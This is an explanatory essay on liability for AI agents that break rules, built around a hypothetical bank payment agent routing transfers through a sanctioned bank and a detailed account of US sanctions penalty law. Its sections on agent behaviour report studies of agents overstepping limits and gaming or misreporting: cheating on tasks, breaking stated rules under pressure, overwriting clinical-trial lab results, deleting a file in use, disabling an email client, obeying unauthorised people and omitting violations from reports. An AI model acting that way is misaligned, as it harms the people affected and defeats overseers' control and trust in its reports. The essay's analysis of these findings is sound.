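# Strict liability for violations caused by AI agents: what sanctions enforcement teaches about incentives

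## What do strict liability, negligence and intent mean when software does the acting?

Lawmakers commonly use three standards to decide who is legally responsible for a violation or harm. Under strict liability, a party is liable even if it was careful and didn't know about the violation or harm. Under negligence, it is liable only if it took less care than the law requires. Under an intent standard, it is liable only if it meant to do the forbidden act or knew it was doing it. US economic sanctions, which the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) enforces, carry strict civil liability, with lower penalties for companies that have good compliance programs.

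Lawyers developed all three standards for human conduct. The standards fit AI agents awkwardly, because an agent can break a rule that nobody told it to break. An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as sending payments or changing files, in pursuit of a goal. When it breaks a rule, the deployer, which puts the agent to work and decides its task, permissions and supervision, may be liable, and so may the developer, which trained or built the model the agent runs on. Neither can be sure of its liability. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, told investors before its 2026 share offering that existing liability doctrines "were developed in the context of human decision-making". It also cites the Emerging Payments Association Asia, a payments industry body, which found no agreed standard in the Asia-Pacific region for who is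 liable when an agent exceeds its mandate.

### A payment agent and a blocked bank

Suppose a US bank uses an agent to complete customers' international transfers quickly and cheaply. These transfers often pass through intermediary banks, which the agent chooses. One fast, cheap intermediary is a blocked person, meaning that US persons must freeze its property and may not deal with it. The agent sends some transfers through it, which nobody at the bank ordered or noticed. The money arrives, the customers are content, and the agent's figures for speed and cost improve.

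Real payment work already involves trade-offs of this kind. *AI Agents for Cash Management in Payment Systems* describes experiments in which ChatGPT's reasoning model was given simulated payment queues and asked to balance the speed of settlement against the cash it tied up. Without special training, the model came close to what careful human cash managers do. But it only made recommendations, while the agent in the example moves the money itself.

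The agent misoptimized, meaning that it pursued the stated goal in a way that broke a rule the deployer wanted it to keep. The instruction mentioned speed and cost but not the law, which instructions to people often leave out too. In *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, Gabison and Xian (2025) argue that such gaps are unavoidable because no one could feasibly write every possible scenario into a task description. Engineers use a narrower term, reward hacking, which *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) defines as satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent. Here the checks are fees and settlement times.

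An ordinary software bug is different. If a programming mistake makes the bank's screening software skip names with accents, the software has departed from its design, and an engineer can correct the faulty line. The payment agent followed its design by finding a fast, cheap route. There is no single faulty line to correct, and the agent will tend to take the next cheap forbidden route too.

Misuse is different because a person has the forbidden aim. An employee who uses the agent to secretly send money to the blocked bank is breaking sanctions with a new tool. The agent may also follow a bad instruction, either from a manager who has the wrong bank in mind or from someone with no right to give orders. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty researchers spent two weeks probing agents that had email accounts and control of their own computers, and some of the agents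 obeyed people who had no authority over them. Another agent, which was trying to keep a secret and had no tool for deleting an email, disabled its entire email client. That case is much closer to misoptimization, since the goal was legitimate and the agent came up with the drastic means. The distinction matters in law because misuse and bad instructions involve a person whose knowledge or carelessness a court can examine, while misoptimization may involve no such person.

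### How often agents break rules

The most recent comparison comes from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that the security startup Gray Swan launched in December 2026. One test measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. *AI 作弊率测试出炉* (2026), a Chinese financial news report on the launch from 东方财富网, gives cheating rates of 50.9% for SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

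The test used 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments and repeated each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one run, an agent told to free up storage deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it. The margins of error are wide (1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, which scored 4.1%), so small differences among the best agents mean little, but the gap between the best and worst is far too large to be chance. The percentages are not rates of law-breaking, because cheating here also includes tampering with the scoring software, which has no close equivalent in a bank.

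In *Unfinished-Bench*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) report an experiment that more closely matches the payment example. They placed 12 models whose weights anyone can download in simulated organizations with internal documents, chat and work tools. Each of the 97 scenarios contains a task that the agent can finish only by breaking a rule. In one, company rules say that two people must sign off on any payment, but the agent can see in the payment tool that only one has. To follow the rule, the agent has to leave the task unfinished and report back.

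When the rule appeared only in an internal document, the agents broke it in 32.2% of runs. The researchers then told the agents to see the task through and sent automatic reminders whenever they stopped early, and the figure rose to 43.6%. Individual models ranged from 1.0% to 89.7%. Ignorance of the rule explains very few of these violations. Of the violations under pressure to finish, 98.3% came after the rule had appeared in front of the agent, and in a sample the researchers examined more closely, the agent had restated the rule in its reasoning text in 87 of 98 cases. The agents usually justified breaking the rule by citing the user's goal. One agent noted that a special payment option was for re-sending payments the bank had returned, and then used it for something else.

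AI agents can also break rules without being ordered to produce a result. Li, Fung and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*, gave 12 somewhat older models 40 tasks with a performance target. One version of each task demanded the result, and the other only mentioned that a good result would be welcome. Violation rates over both versions ran from 0.0% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 62.8% for Grok 4.20 (the match with Gray Swan's top figure is a coincidence). Without the demand, Grok 4.20 still broke the rules in 56.4% of runs. GPT-5.5 broke them more often without the demand than with it, 25.0% against 17.5%, though with 40 runs of each version that difference may be noise. In one run, a different model had a quota of 50 patients to invite to a clinical trial. Only 30 qualified, and the model overwrote the laboratory results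 of the 25 who did not. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) also found cheating in evaluations where nobody had prompted the model to cheat.

Lee and Li and their colleagues built scenarios in which the rule and the goal conflict. Their results show that violations are common in such conflicts, and that the rate depends heavily on which model the deployer picks and how hard the deployer pushes it. Nobody knows how often these conflicts arise in ordinary work, so the numbers don't predict how often a real payment agent would use a blocked bank.

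### The limits a deployer can set

The deployer's precautions are choosing a better-behaved model and placing limits on the agent. All of them burden the deployer, which is why its incentives matter.

| Limit | In the payment example | What it costs the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions | The agent proposes routes but cannot release money | Staff must release every payment |
| Hard prohibitions | The payment software rejects any route through a listed name | False matches delay lawful transfers |
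| Spending caps | The agent can move only a set sum per day | Large transfers wait |
| Human approval | An employee confirms each new intermediary | Wages and delay |
| Testing | The bank runs trials in which the cheapest route is a forbidden one | A later launch |
| Logging | A separate system records every route | Storage, and people to read the records |
| Not deploying | Staff or simpler software choose the routes | The bank gives up the savings |

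Finance companies are already discussing most of these. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Make Cross-Border Payments Faster* (2026) says the near-term opportunity is to automate the manual work around a payment without giving AI the authority to move money. Cao's *Before giving AI agents power, bankers should ask questions* (2026) says banks should settle how much to delegate, what an error would lead to and who can intervene. *Policy Cards* (2025) includes a worked design for a retail bank's payments agent. The design ties each rule on what the agent may do to evidence, such as the recipient's screening score and the reference number of any case passed to a human, so that an auditor can trace each decision.

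Some limits are stronger than others. A written instruction is easy to add and helps considerably. Lee and colleagues found that violations under pressure fell from 43.6% to 8.5% when the user stated the rule in the task itself. For a bank that makes thousands of transfers a day, 8.5% of conflicts is still many violations, and software that blocks the prohibited route works whether or not the agent complies. In the sample that Lee and colleagues examined closely, agents most often broke the rule by using an emergency option after the normal route had failed, which suggests removing their access to such options. The logs also have to come from a source other than the agent, because its final reports often left out the violation. Shapira and colleagues also saw agents report a task as complete when the state of the computer showed otherwise.

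When a breach is discovered also matters. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) gives a case in which a kill switch or a cap on the agent's actions works as designed, but the breach comes to light on day 30 of an investigation period under Regulation E, the US rule on consumers' electronic transfers. By then it is too late to meet the deadline.

### Applying the three standards

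Whichever standard applies, the bank cannot defend itself by saying that the rules predate its agent. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* points out that older law on payments and financial crime governs the agent's behavior, even though the people who drafted that law did not have AI in mind.

Under an intent standard, the authorities would have to prove that the bank meant to deal with the blocked bank or knew that it was doing so. In practice they would look for a person with that intent or knowledge, and in the example there is none. The agent's log might contain the prohibition word for word, but intent standards were developed around what people know. No employee had read the log, so the bank pays nothing.

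Negligence depends on what the bank did rather than what it knew. *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms* (Herbosch, 2025) explains that the claimant must prove that the company failed to act as a reasonable person would, and that this failure caused the harm. Gabison and Xian describe two forms of negligence that fit the use of an agent. Negligent selection would mean the bank picked the model without proper checks, for instance by ignoring published test results. Negligent supervision would mean the bank failed to monitor or control the agent while it was running.

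How much care is enough? US courts sometimes use the Learned Hand test, named after an American judge. A party is negligent if it skipped a precaution whose cost, B, was less than the probability of the harm, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L:

B < P × L

Suppose automatic screening of routes would cost the bank $200,000 a year and remove a 10% yearly chance of a violation that does $5 million of harm. The expected harm is $500,000 a year, which is more than the screening costs, so a bank without screening is negligent. If the bank did have screening, but the agent found a route through a subsidiary that no reasonable screening system would have caught, the bank would owe nothing under negligence for the same violation. The claimant also has to obtain the evidence, most of which the bank and the developer hold. Herbosch adds that it may be unclear whether a harm came from substandard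 development or from the flaws that even a good system has, and that lawyers and judges without technical training find this especially hard to assess.

Strict liability removes that inquiry. The enforcer has to prove that the law covers the bank and that the transfers went through a blocked person. The bank pays even if it had every limit in the table, although its precautions may reduce the amount.

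A bank that pays on this basis has not necessarily done anything blameworthy. Blame matters mainly in criminal law, where the state can imprison people as well as fine them. Prosecutors must prove their case beyond reasonable doubt, and for serious crimes they must usually prove a guilty state of mind. In a civil case, a losing defendant normally has to pay money, and the claim generally only has to be more likely true than not. Criminal and civil law can both apply to the same conduct. US sanctions law, for example, reserves criminal punishment for willful violations and imposes civil penalties without requiring fault.

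### Compensation, penalties and the right limits

Civil payments also come in two kinds, compensation and penalties. Suppose another bank along the route spots the blocked bank and freezes a customer's transfer, and the customer loses an order because its supplier wasn't paid. The customer can seek compensation, which goes to the victim and depends on the size of the loss. The state can separately demand a penalty for the forbidden dealing, even if every transfer arrived and no customer lost money.

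Payments for sanctions violations are penalties, which makes comparisons with accident law difficult. The victim of a car crash knows about it and has a reason to sue, but nobody in the original payment example has a loss to complain of, so the violation comes to light only if the authorities or the bank find it. A statute and an agency's guidelines determine the amount, rather than an injured person's bills. Economists' standard case for strict liability assumes that the injurer pays for the harm it does, and a penalty may be far above or below that.

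The incentive question is which standard leads a deployer to choose the right limits. The right limits minimize the sum of their cost and the expected harm that remains, including harm to people outside the company. A deployer that cares about profit instead minimizes the cost of the limits plus what it expects to pay in liability. As a result, Herbosch writes, a company may forgo a safety investment if the expected liability claims are lower than the cost of the precaution.

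In the example, screening is worth having because it costs $200,000 and prevents $500,000 in expected harm. Under an intent standard, the bank saves $200,000 by leaving it out. Under negligence, the bank buys the screening if it expects a claimant to be able to prove that screening was missing and that its absence caused the harm. Under strict liability, with a penalty equal to the harm and certain detection, leaving out screening costs the bank an expected $500,000, so the bank buys it. If the authorities catch only one violation in five, the expected penalty falls to $100,000, and the bank does better without screening even under strict liability.

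## How does US sanctions law penalize violations nobody intended?

The bank in the payment example would answer to OFAC under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the 1977 statute behind most US sanctions programs. The act's penalty section in the U.S. Code, *Penalties* (2023), makes it unlawful to violate a sanctions rule, to attempt or conspire to violate one, or to cause a violation. The government may impose a civil penalty on "any person who commits an unlawful act". The civil provision does not require intent, knowledge or carelessness, and that omission is the legal basis for strict liability. The criminal provision covers only willful acts and carries a fine of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison.

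The civil maximum for each violation is now $377,700 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. Congress set the fixed amount at $250,000 in the Act in 2007, and inflation adjustments have since raised it, most recently in January 2025 (OFAC, 2025). There was no increase in 2026 because a lapse in government funding left no price data for October 2025, as the White House budget office (OMB) explained in *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026*. Agencies therefore keep using the 2025 amounts, according to Baker McKenzie's *US Inflation Adjustment for Federal Civil Monetary Penalties Nixed for 2026*.

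### From apparent violation to response

OFAC rarely needs to impose the maximum penalty, and it has published guidelines for deciding on a lower penalty or none. They are an appendix to the *Reporting, Procedures and Penalties Regulations* (1997) in the eCFR, the government's continuously updated online edition of federal rules.

Suppose the agent made 100 payments of $5,000 each through the blocked bank before anyone noticed. OFAC would call these 100 apparent violations, its term for actual or possible breaches of sanctions law. It can demand more information from the deployer, by subpoena if necessary. The deployer should have that information, because anyone who engages in a transaction under the sanctions rules must keep a full and accurate record of it for at least ten years. Deployers in this field therefore already have a legal duty to keep records of what their agents do with money.

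OFAC then has five main responses, from mildest to most severe:

- It can take no action, if the evidence is too thin or the conduct does not merit a response.
- It can send a cautionary letter, which expresses concern (for example, that the bank is not exercising due diligence) without a final decision on whether a violation occurred.
- It can issue a finding of violation, which formally determines that the bank broke the law but costs it no money.
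- It can impose a civil penalty.
- It can refer the case for criminal investigation, and may impose a civil penalty as well.

If OFAC decides on a penalty, it first sends the bank a notice listing the alleged violations and the amount it proposes. The bank can reply in writing and argue for less. The final penalty may not exceed the proposed amount by more than 10% unless OFAC sends a revised notice. If the two sides settle instead, OFAC makes no final determination that the bank broke the law.

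### How fault comes back in

OFAC uses eleven General Factors, lettered A to K, to choose among these responses and to set the amount of any penalty. Five of them (A, B, E, F and G) concern the company's state of mind, its precautions or its conduct after the violation, none of which affects whether it is liable.

Factor A is whether the violation was willful or reckless. A violation is willful when the violator decides to act knowing that the act breaks US law. Recklessness includes failing to exercise "a minimal degree of caution or care" and ignoring warning signs. OFAC also considers whether the company hid its conduct, whether it had prior notice that such conduct was illegal, how senior the people involved were, and whether the violation was isolated or part of a pattern.

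Nobody at the bank acted willfully, but it is harder to say whether the bank was reckless. If it let the agent release money with no screening, OFAC could treat published tests of agents breaking rules to finish a task as a warning sign that the bank ignored. A bank that had screened routes and run its own trials would have a good answer. Any deployer would find it harder to answer whether the violations form a pattern, because an agent that finds a cheap forbidden route will probably use it again, and the repeated violations can look like repeated bad choices by the bank.

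Factor B is awareness of the conduct, whether or not the company knew it was illegal. A manager who saw payments going to the blocked bank but wrongly thought they were lawful would count as aware. OFAC also considers whether the company had reason to know, meaning that it should have found out from readily available information with reasonable diligence. This is close to a negligence test, but it affects OFAC's response and the size of the penalty rather than whether the company is liable.

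For a corporation, awareness depends mainly on what supervisors, managers and senior officers knew. An agent is none of these, so the name of a blocked bank in the agent's log would not by itself amount to actual knowledge. But the log is readily available information, and a manager who could have opened it has reason to know what was in it. OFAC also distinguishes between a business process designed to shield the company from knowledge and one that made knowledge difficult for legitimate reasons. Awareness would therefore weigh heavily against a deployer that turned off logging so that nobody would see the routes, and much less against one that automated its routing for speed, kept the logs and checked samples of them.

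Factor E is the company's compliance program at the time of the violation. The program should match the company's risks, and OFAC provides a chart that financial institutions can use to assess theirs. A stable local customer base and no international transfers indicate low risk, while many transfers, including international ones, indicate high risk. The chart also covers management commitment, staffing, training and quality control. A bank that uses an agent to route international payments is therefore in a high-risk line of business, and it would get little credit for a program adequate for a small local lender. Most of the limits in the earlier table, such as screening, testing and human approval, would count as part of the compliance program.

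Factor F is the company's response once it learns of the violation, including whether it stopped the conduct immediately, found the causes, informed senior management, looked for other violations and adopted better controls. The bank could suspend the agent's authority to make payments, trace every route in the logs and install software that rejects the blocked bank. Even a company that had no compliance program can earn credit by building one. Alone, this factor would give a deployer some reason to postpone precautions until something went wrong, so it is important that factor E gives credit for an existing program.

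Factor G is cooperation with OFAC. OFAC treats a company more leniently if it provides all the relevant information without waiting for a subpoena, looks for related violations and answers promptly. OFAC may also ask the company to sign a tolling agreement, which pauses the legal deadline for bringing a case. OFAC counts signing in the company's favor but does not hold a refusal against it.

The remaining factors have less to do with fault. Factor C covers the harm to the sanctions program, including how much the target gained and whether OFAC would have licensed the transaction. Factor D covers the company's sophistication, size and recent sanctions history. It also includes how the company's violations compare with its total volume of transactions, which helps a bank whose agent erred in 100 of several million transfers. Factor H is timing, since a violation is easier to excuse if it happens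 just after a name is added to the blocked list. Factor I covers penalties from other agencies, J the deterrent effect on similar companies, and K anything else relevant to a proportionate response.

### Four starting amounts

If OFAC decides to impose a penalty, it starts with a base amount that depends on whether the case is egregious, whether the company voluntarily disclosed the violation, and the value of each transaction.

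OFAC's director or deputy director decides whether a case is egregious, meaning "a particularly serious violation of the law calling for a strong enforcement response". They generally give substantial weight to factors A to D, with particular emphasis on willfulness or recklessness and on awareness. A deployer's fault therefore affects the penalty most through this decision.

A company's report to OFAC counts as a voluntary self-disclosure only if it arrives before, or at the same time as, any government agency discovers the violation or a similar one. Senior management must authorize the report, and it doesn't count if the company made it because an official suggested or ordered it. A misleading or materially incomplete report doesn't count either, but the company can send a short notice first and the details within a reasonable time afterward.

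Payment companies can also lose the disclosure credit because of another company's report. Suppose another bank along the route recognizes the blocked bank and freezes one of the 100 payments. It has to report the frozen funds to OFAC within ten business days. Once it does, the first bank loses the credit, even if its own report arrived earlier. The loss can extend to all 100 payments, because the rule covers reports of a "substantially similar" violation in the same series. OFAC defended this in its *Economic Sanctions Enforcement Guidelines* (2009) on the ground that the credit is meant to bring in violations it would not otherwise have learned of. It also refused an exception for companies that report in good faith, because it had no workable way to judge good faith.

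For an undisclosed case that is not egregious, OFAC sets the base penalty according to the size of each transaction. The penalty is $1,000 for a transaction under $1,000, $10,000 for one from $1,000 to just under $10,000, and $25,000 for one from $10,000 to just under $25,000. It continues to rise in steps, reaching $200,000 for a transaction just under $200,000 and $377,700 for one of $200,000 or more. Each $5,000 payment in the example therefore carries a base penalty of $10,000. The table applies the rules in the eCFR to the example.

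| | The bank disclosed the violations | The bank did not |
|---|---|---|
| Not egregious | Half the transaction value, at most $188,850 per violation: 100 × $2,500 = **$250,000** | The schedule amount, at most $377,700 per violation: 100 × $10,000 = **$1,000,000** |
| Egregious | Half the statutory maximum: 100 × $188,850 = **$18,885,000** | The statutory maximum: 100 × $377,700 = **$37,770,000** |

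The statutory maximum for each $5,000 payment is the fixed sum of $377,700, because twice the payment's value is only $10,000. A hundred such payments, worth $500,000 in total, can thus lead to a base penalty of half that sum or more than 75 times it. Disclosure reduces the base penalty by three quarters in an ordinary case and by half in an egregious one. A finding that the case is egregious has a much larger effect, multiplying the base penalty by about 38 if the violations were not disclosed and by about 76 if they were.

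The number of violations also affects the penalty, often more than the amount of money involved. If the agent had sent the same $500,000 in one payment, the undisclosed base penalty would be $377,700 in the ordinary case and $1 million in the egregious case. Splitting the sum into 100 payments raises the egregious figure to $37.77 million. Because an agent can make small payments very quickly, it would help to cap the number of payments through any new intermediary, whereas capping the size of each payment would not reduce this exposure.

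### Adjusting the base penalty

OFAC then raises or lowers the base penalty based on the General Factors, but never above the statutory maximum. The guidelines give percentages for only two adjustments. Substantial cooperation by a company that did not make a voluntary self-disclosure generally reduces the base penalty by 25% to 40%. A first violation generally reduces it by up to 25%, and a company qualifies if it has had no penalty notice or finding of violation in the previous five years. OFAC treats a group of similar violations in one case as a single violation for this purpose, so the bank could still qualify after a hundred similar payments.

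If a bank that didn't disclose its violation received the full reductions for cooperation and a first violation, OFAC would lower its $1 million penalty by 65% to $350,000. That is still more than the $250,000 starting point for a bank that did disclose. A full first-violation reduction would lower the disclosing bank's penalty to $187,500, and cooperation might reduce it further.

Neither a good compliance program nor a prompt remedy reduces a penalty by a set percentage, so the bank cannot calculate in advance how much its screening software would lower one. Evidence of care can still keep a case out of the egregious row or persuade OFAC to send a letter instead of imposing a penalty, but OFAC makes both decisions.

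So a bank can violate sanctions without being at fault, but the size of the penalty depends largely on fault. If two banks' agents made the same 100 prohibited payments, both banks would have broken the law. A bank that had tested its agent, screened its routes and reported the problem as soon as it found it might pay $187,500 or less, perhaps nothing. A bank that had ignored repeated warnings and kept quiet would face a starting penalty of $37.77 million, about 200 times as much.

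The careful bank is still worse off than under a negligence rule, where it would owe nothing. Its penalty depends on whether its evidence of care persuades OFAC, so a deployer has a strong reason to document the limits it places on an AI agent before anything goes wrong.

### What the courts have required

Some sanctions rules do require fault, which OFAC must then prove. In *Epsilon Electronics, Inc. v. United States Department of the Treasury* (2017), the D.C. Circuit considered a rule against exporting goods to a third country with knowledge, or reason to know, that the recipient specifically intends to send them on to Iran. The court noted that nobody argued this was a strict liability rule. OFAC had fined Epsilon, a California wholesaler of car audio equipment, $4,073,000 for 39 shipments to Asra, a distributor in Dubai.

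The court held that OFAC did not have to show that the goods had reached Iran. It also accepted circumstantial evidence that Epsilon had reason to know they were intended for Iran. Asra advertised its Iranian sales network on its public English-language website and listed dealers only in Iran, and Epsilon had copied photographs from that site into a gallery labeled "Iran" on its own. The court found this evidence sufficient for the 34 shipments from 2008 to 2011. It sent back the findings on the last five shipments, in 2012, because OFAC had not explained why it disbelieved emails from Asra's manager suggesting that those goods were for a new shop in Dubai. It also sent back the whole penalty, because OFAC had treated the later shipments as a reason to penalize the earlier ones more severely. One of the three judges would have sent back all 39 findings because, in that judge's view, OFAC's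 decision was unclear about whether the goods had to arrive in Iran.

This reason-to-know test does not help the bank in the payment example, because the bank dealt directly with a blocked person. It could help a company whose agent sells goods through a foreign distributor. But the company would find it hard to argue that it could not have checked the distributor's public website if its agent could have read the site in seconds.

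The case also shows how much a finding of egregiousness can raise a penalty. OFAC sent Epsilon a cautionary letter in January 2012 about an earlier shipment to Tehran, and it treated the five shipments after that letter as egregious. They were worth $35,629 in total, and two of them were worth just over $100 each. Their base penalty was the maximum at the time, $250,000 each, for a total of $1,250,000, or about $35 per dollar of goods. The other 34 shipments were worth about $3.37 million, and their base penalty was $2,823,000, or 84 cents per dollar of goods.

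A penalty can also fail because the rule was unclear. In *Exxon Mobil Corporation et al v. Mnuchin et al* (2019), a judge in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas threw out a $2 million penalty because OFAC had not given fair notice of what it prohibited. The Treasury had blocked Igor Sechin, the president of the Russian state oil company Rosneft, but not Rosneft itself. In May 2014 Sechin signed eight contracts with Exxon on Rosneft's behalf. OFAC argued that his signature was a service Exxon had received from a blocked person.

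The test was whether a company acting in good faith could identify the agency's standards with "ascertainable certainty" from the regulations and other public statements. The judge found that it could not. The regulations did not define when a company "receives" a service. White House officials had said that they were targeting the personal assets of people like Sechin and not the companies they managed, though they had also said that Americans could not do business with those people. OFAC had warned against contracts signed by a blocked official, but only under its Burma program, and it had cautioned in its regulations that similar language might have different meanings in different programs. OFAC did not publish a clear answer for the Ukraine-related program until August 2014, after Exxon had signed. Exxon had never asked OFAC for guidance, which the judge considered risky and perhaps imprudent.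 This counted against Exxon but did not decide the case, because the agency has the duty to give notice.

JD Supra's *Court Vacates $2 Million OFAC Penalty* notes that the ruling is not binding outside the district and rests on unusual facts. The defense also concerns unclear law, so it doesn't help a company that didn't know the facts. The rule against dealing with a bank on the blocked list is clear, so the deployer in the example could not use this defense just because its agent had acted unexpectedly. But an agent that looks for cheap routes may also find arrangements whose legality OFAC has never addressed. The deployer would have a much better case in that situation, at least until OFAC published an answer.

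Neither court decided whether a very large penalty for a small, unintended violation is constitutional. Epsilon had raised the issue, but the D.C. Circuit did not reach it. Arnold & Porter's *Gracetown, Inc. Challenges OFAC's $7.1 Million Penalty in Court* (2026) describes a New York property manager that has since raised it again. Between 2018 and 2020, Gracetown received 24 loan payments, totaling $31,250, linked to the blocked Russian businessman Oleg Deripaska, after OFAC had told it that such dealings were prohibited. OFAC found the case egregious and imposed a $7.1 million penalty, more than 200 times the amount received. Gracetown blames "negligent administrative oversight" and complains that it received no credit for disclosing the payments in 2022 or for being a first offender. If the payments were of equal size, the base penalty would have been $240,000 under the schedule for cases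 that are not egregious, so most of the dispute over the amount is about fault.

Gracetown argues that the penalty is an excessive fine and that it was entitled to a jury. The jury argument relies on *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), in which the Supreme Court held that the US securities regulator could not impose fraud penalties through its in-house process. The Congressional Research Service's *Two Years After SEC v. Jarkesy* (2026) finds that appeals courts have since disagreed about how broadly the decision applies. The Supreme Court has historically allowed agencies to decide cases without a jury in some areas, including foreign commerce, which favors OFAC. In 2026 the Court added that the right to a jury applies only if an agency's order to pay is binding. That may favor Gracetown, since an OFAC penalty notice creates a debt to the government. Even with a jury, the government would not have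 to prove fault to establish a violation of a strict liability rule.

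## How did the sanctions guidelines come to combine strict liability with credit for compliance?

OFAC developed its guidelines between 2003 and 2009, and much of the debate was about how far a company's fault should affect its penalty. Congress had already made civil liability strict by leaving fault out of the civil provision. But it had not told OFAC how to set penalties below the maximum, and banks and exporters wanted their precautions to reduce those penalties as much as possible.

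### A proposal for everyone, then a rule for banks

OFAC proposed its first general enforcement guidelines in January 2003 and used them as a framework for its cases, though it never made them final. The proposal sorted the facts of a case into aggravating and mitigating factors. This didn't work very well because the same consideration appeared on both lists. Fixing the problem after a violation was a mitigating factor, and failing to fix it was an aggravating one.

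In January 2006 OFAC replaced the proposal, for banks only, with procedures built around risk-based compliance, in which a company concentrates its precautions where violations are most likely instead of checking everything equally. OFAC attached risk matrices, the forerunners of the chart in today's guidelines. The approach appeals to banks because they can't examine every transfer by hand, and it gives them credit for allocating their effort sensibly even when they miss a violation.

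### Congress raises the maximum

In October 2007 Congress raised the maximum civil penalty from $50,000 per violation to $250,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater. A $10 million transfer that had exposed a bank to a $50,000 penalty now exposed it to $20 million. The new maximum also applied to pending cases.

In September 2008 OFAC responded by withdrawing both earlier texts and issuing a single set of guidelines for all companies, effective immediately. It said the higher maximums should be reserved for the most serious cases, so it introduced a largely fault-based distinction between egregious and non-egregious cases, and expected most to be non-egregious. It also replaced the two lists with the General Factors, each of which can count for or against a company. Companies would now learn from the first notice what penalty OFAC proposed, rather than only the highest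 one possible.

The larger penalties therefore made fault more important. When the maximum penalty was $50,000 per violation, OFAC could do little to treat careful and reckless companies differently. After 2007 the range of possible penalties was much wider, and OFAC used fault to decide where in that range a company belonged.

But the 2008 rule withdrew the risk matrices along with the bank procedures, and banks worried that OFAC was abandoning risk-based compliance.

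### What industry asked for in 2009

OFAC received 11 sets of comments on the 2008 rule, mostly from associations of banks, insurers, securities firms and exporters. Six of them questioned the apparent move away from risk-based compliance. OFAC replied that it had made no such move. The final rule of November 2009 restored the matrices in a single, slightly edited version and added an explicit reference to risk-based compliance in Factor E, which covers the company's compliance program.

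That was industry's clearest success. OFAC turned down most of the other requests to give fault or precautions more weight.

| What commenters asked for | How OFAC answered |
|---|---|
| For banks, put more weight on the compliance program and less on harm to the sanctions program | No. Harm is as relevant for banks as for anyone else |
| Drop Factor J, on deterrence, and consider only how culpable the company was | No. Enforcement also serves to raise awareness and deter others |
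| Promise no penalties for minor or isolated compliance failures | No. The General Factors already allow for such cases |
| Set a percentage reduction, such as 10% to 25%, for fixing the problem | No. Remedies vary too widely |
| Halve the base penalty in egregious cases | No. That would not reflect how seriously OFAC views them |
| Count good-faith reliance on advice from OFAC's hotline or a lawyer | Yes, if the company can substantiate the advice. It bears on whether the company was willful or reckless |

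OFAC's answer on Factor J comes closest to a theory of incentives. OFAC wanted to influence what other companies do as well as punish blameworthy ones, so it did not consider culpability alone. A penalty can influence other companies even when the company that pays it was only slightly at fault.

Commenters wanted a good-faith test for voluntary self-disclosures, but OFAC considered it unworkable. The test would also have let a company keep its credit if its report contained false information by honest mistake. OFAC refused this too, although it would consider all the circumstances before denying credit because of false information. It did agree that a company's report can still count if another bank has to report the same violation but doesn't.

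The refusal matters to deployers because agents often leave violations out of their final reports, as Lee and colleagues found. A bank that based its disclosure on its agent's account could send OFAC a materially incomplete report while believing it was complete.

Another commenter wanted OFAC to remove "reason to know" from Factor B, so that only actual knowledge would count as awareness. OFAC refused because the change would encourage willful blindness, in which companies avoid learning about violations so that they can deny knowing of them. This concern is especially strong for AI agents, because a deployer can leave their logs unread. If only actual knowledge counted, a bank that never opened the logs would fare better under Factor B than one that read them and reacted too slowly.

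### Rogue employees and disobedient agents

A commenter asked OFAC to make clear that it would not attribute the acts of "rogue employees", including supervisors and managers, to a company that had a reasonable compliance program. Of the requests OFAC received, this one is the most relevant to AI agents.

This would have made a good compliance program a complete defense to violations by disobedient staff, rather than only a reason for OFAC to reduce the penalty or not impose one. In these cases the law would have worked much like a negligence rule.

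OFAC rejected the idea, but it did not say that companies answer for everything their employees do. Whether an act is attributable to the company depends on the facts, and OFAC said it would consider the following:

- the employee's position
- the nature of the conduct, including how long it lasted
- who else knew about it or should have known
- whether the company had a compliance program intended to identify and stop such conduct, and what kind of program it was

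Suppose the bank in the payment example had told its agent never to use a blocked bank, but the agent used one anyway. The bank might argue that the agent had gone rogue. How accurate is the comparison?

The law can hold a rogue employee responsible, but an AI agent isn't a legal person and has no money of its own. If OFAC did not attribute the agent's payments to the bank, there might be nobody to penalize unless the developer was liable. This is a good reason to treat the payments as the bank's own and to use OFAC's four considerations mainly to decide how severe the response should be.

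An employee's position matters because it indicates how much authority the company gave them. The closest equivalent for an agent is its permissions. An agent that can release any payment without approval has the authority of a senior treasury officer, even if the bank thinks of it as a routing tool. If the bank let the agent only propose routes, it would have a better argument that the agent had exceeded its role, but an employee would then have had to approve the forbidden payment.

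Duration is a less useful guide. A human scheme that lasts two years suggests the company had many chances to notice. A company's agent could send 100 payments through a blocked bank in a few minutes, before any reasonable monitoring would have caught it. The short duration would count in the company's favor, even though the company chose to let the agent act faster than its staff could check. It would make more sense to ask how many payments the agent could make before a person or another control could stop it.

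The question of who else knew applies almost unchanged to violations by AI agents, because it is about people. If monitoring software flagged the route and the alert sat unread in a manager's inbox, the manager should have known. If one AI agent detected another's violation and did not report it, it is harder to say that any person should have known, and the question is then whether the bank designed its monitoring properly.

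Agents differ from employees most in what a compliance program can do, and the difference mostly hurts the deployer. Before giving an agent access to money, a bank can test how it behaves in a thousand versions of the same tempting situation, which it can't do with an employee. And since agents sometimes break even a rule stated in the task, a bank that relied on a written instruction alone could hardly describe disobedience as a freak event.

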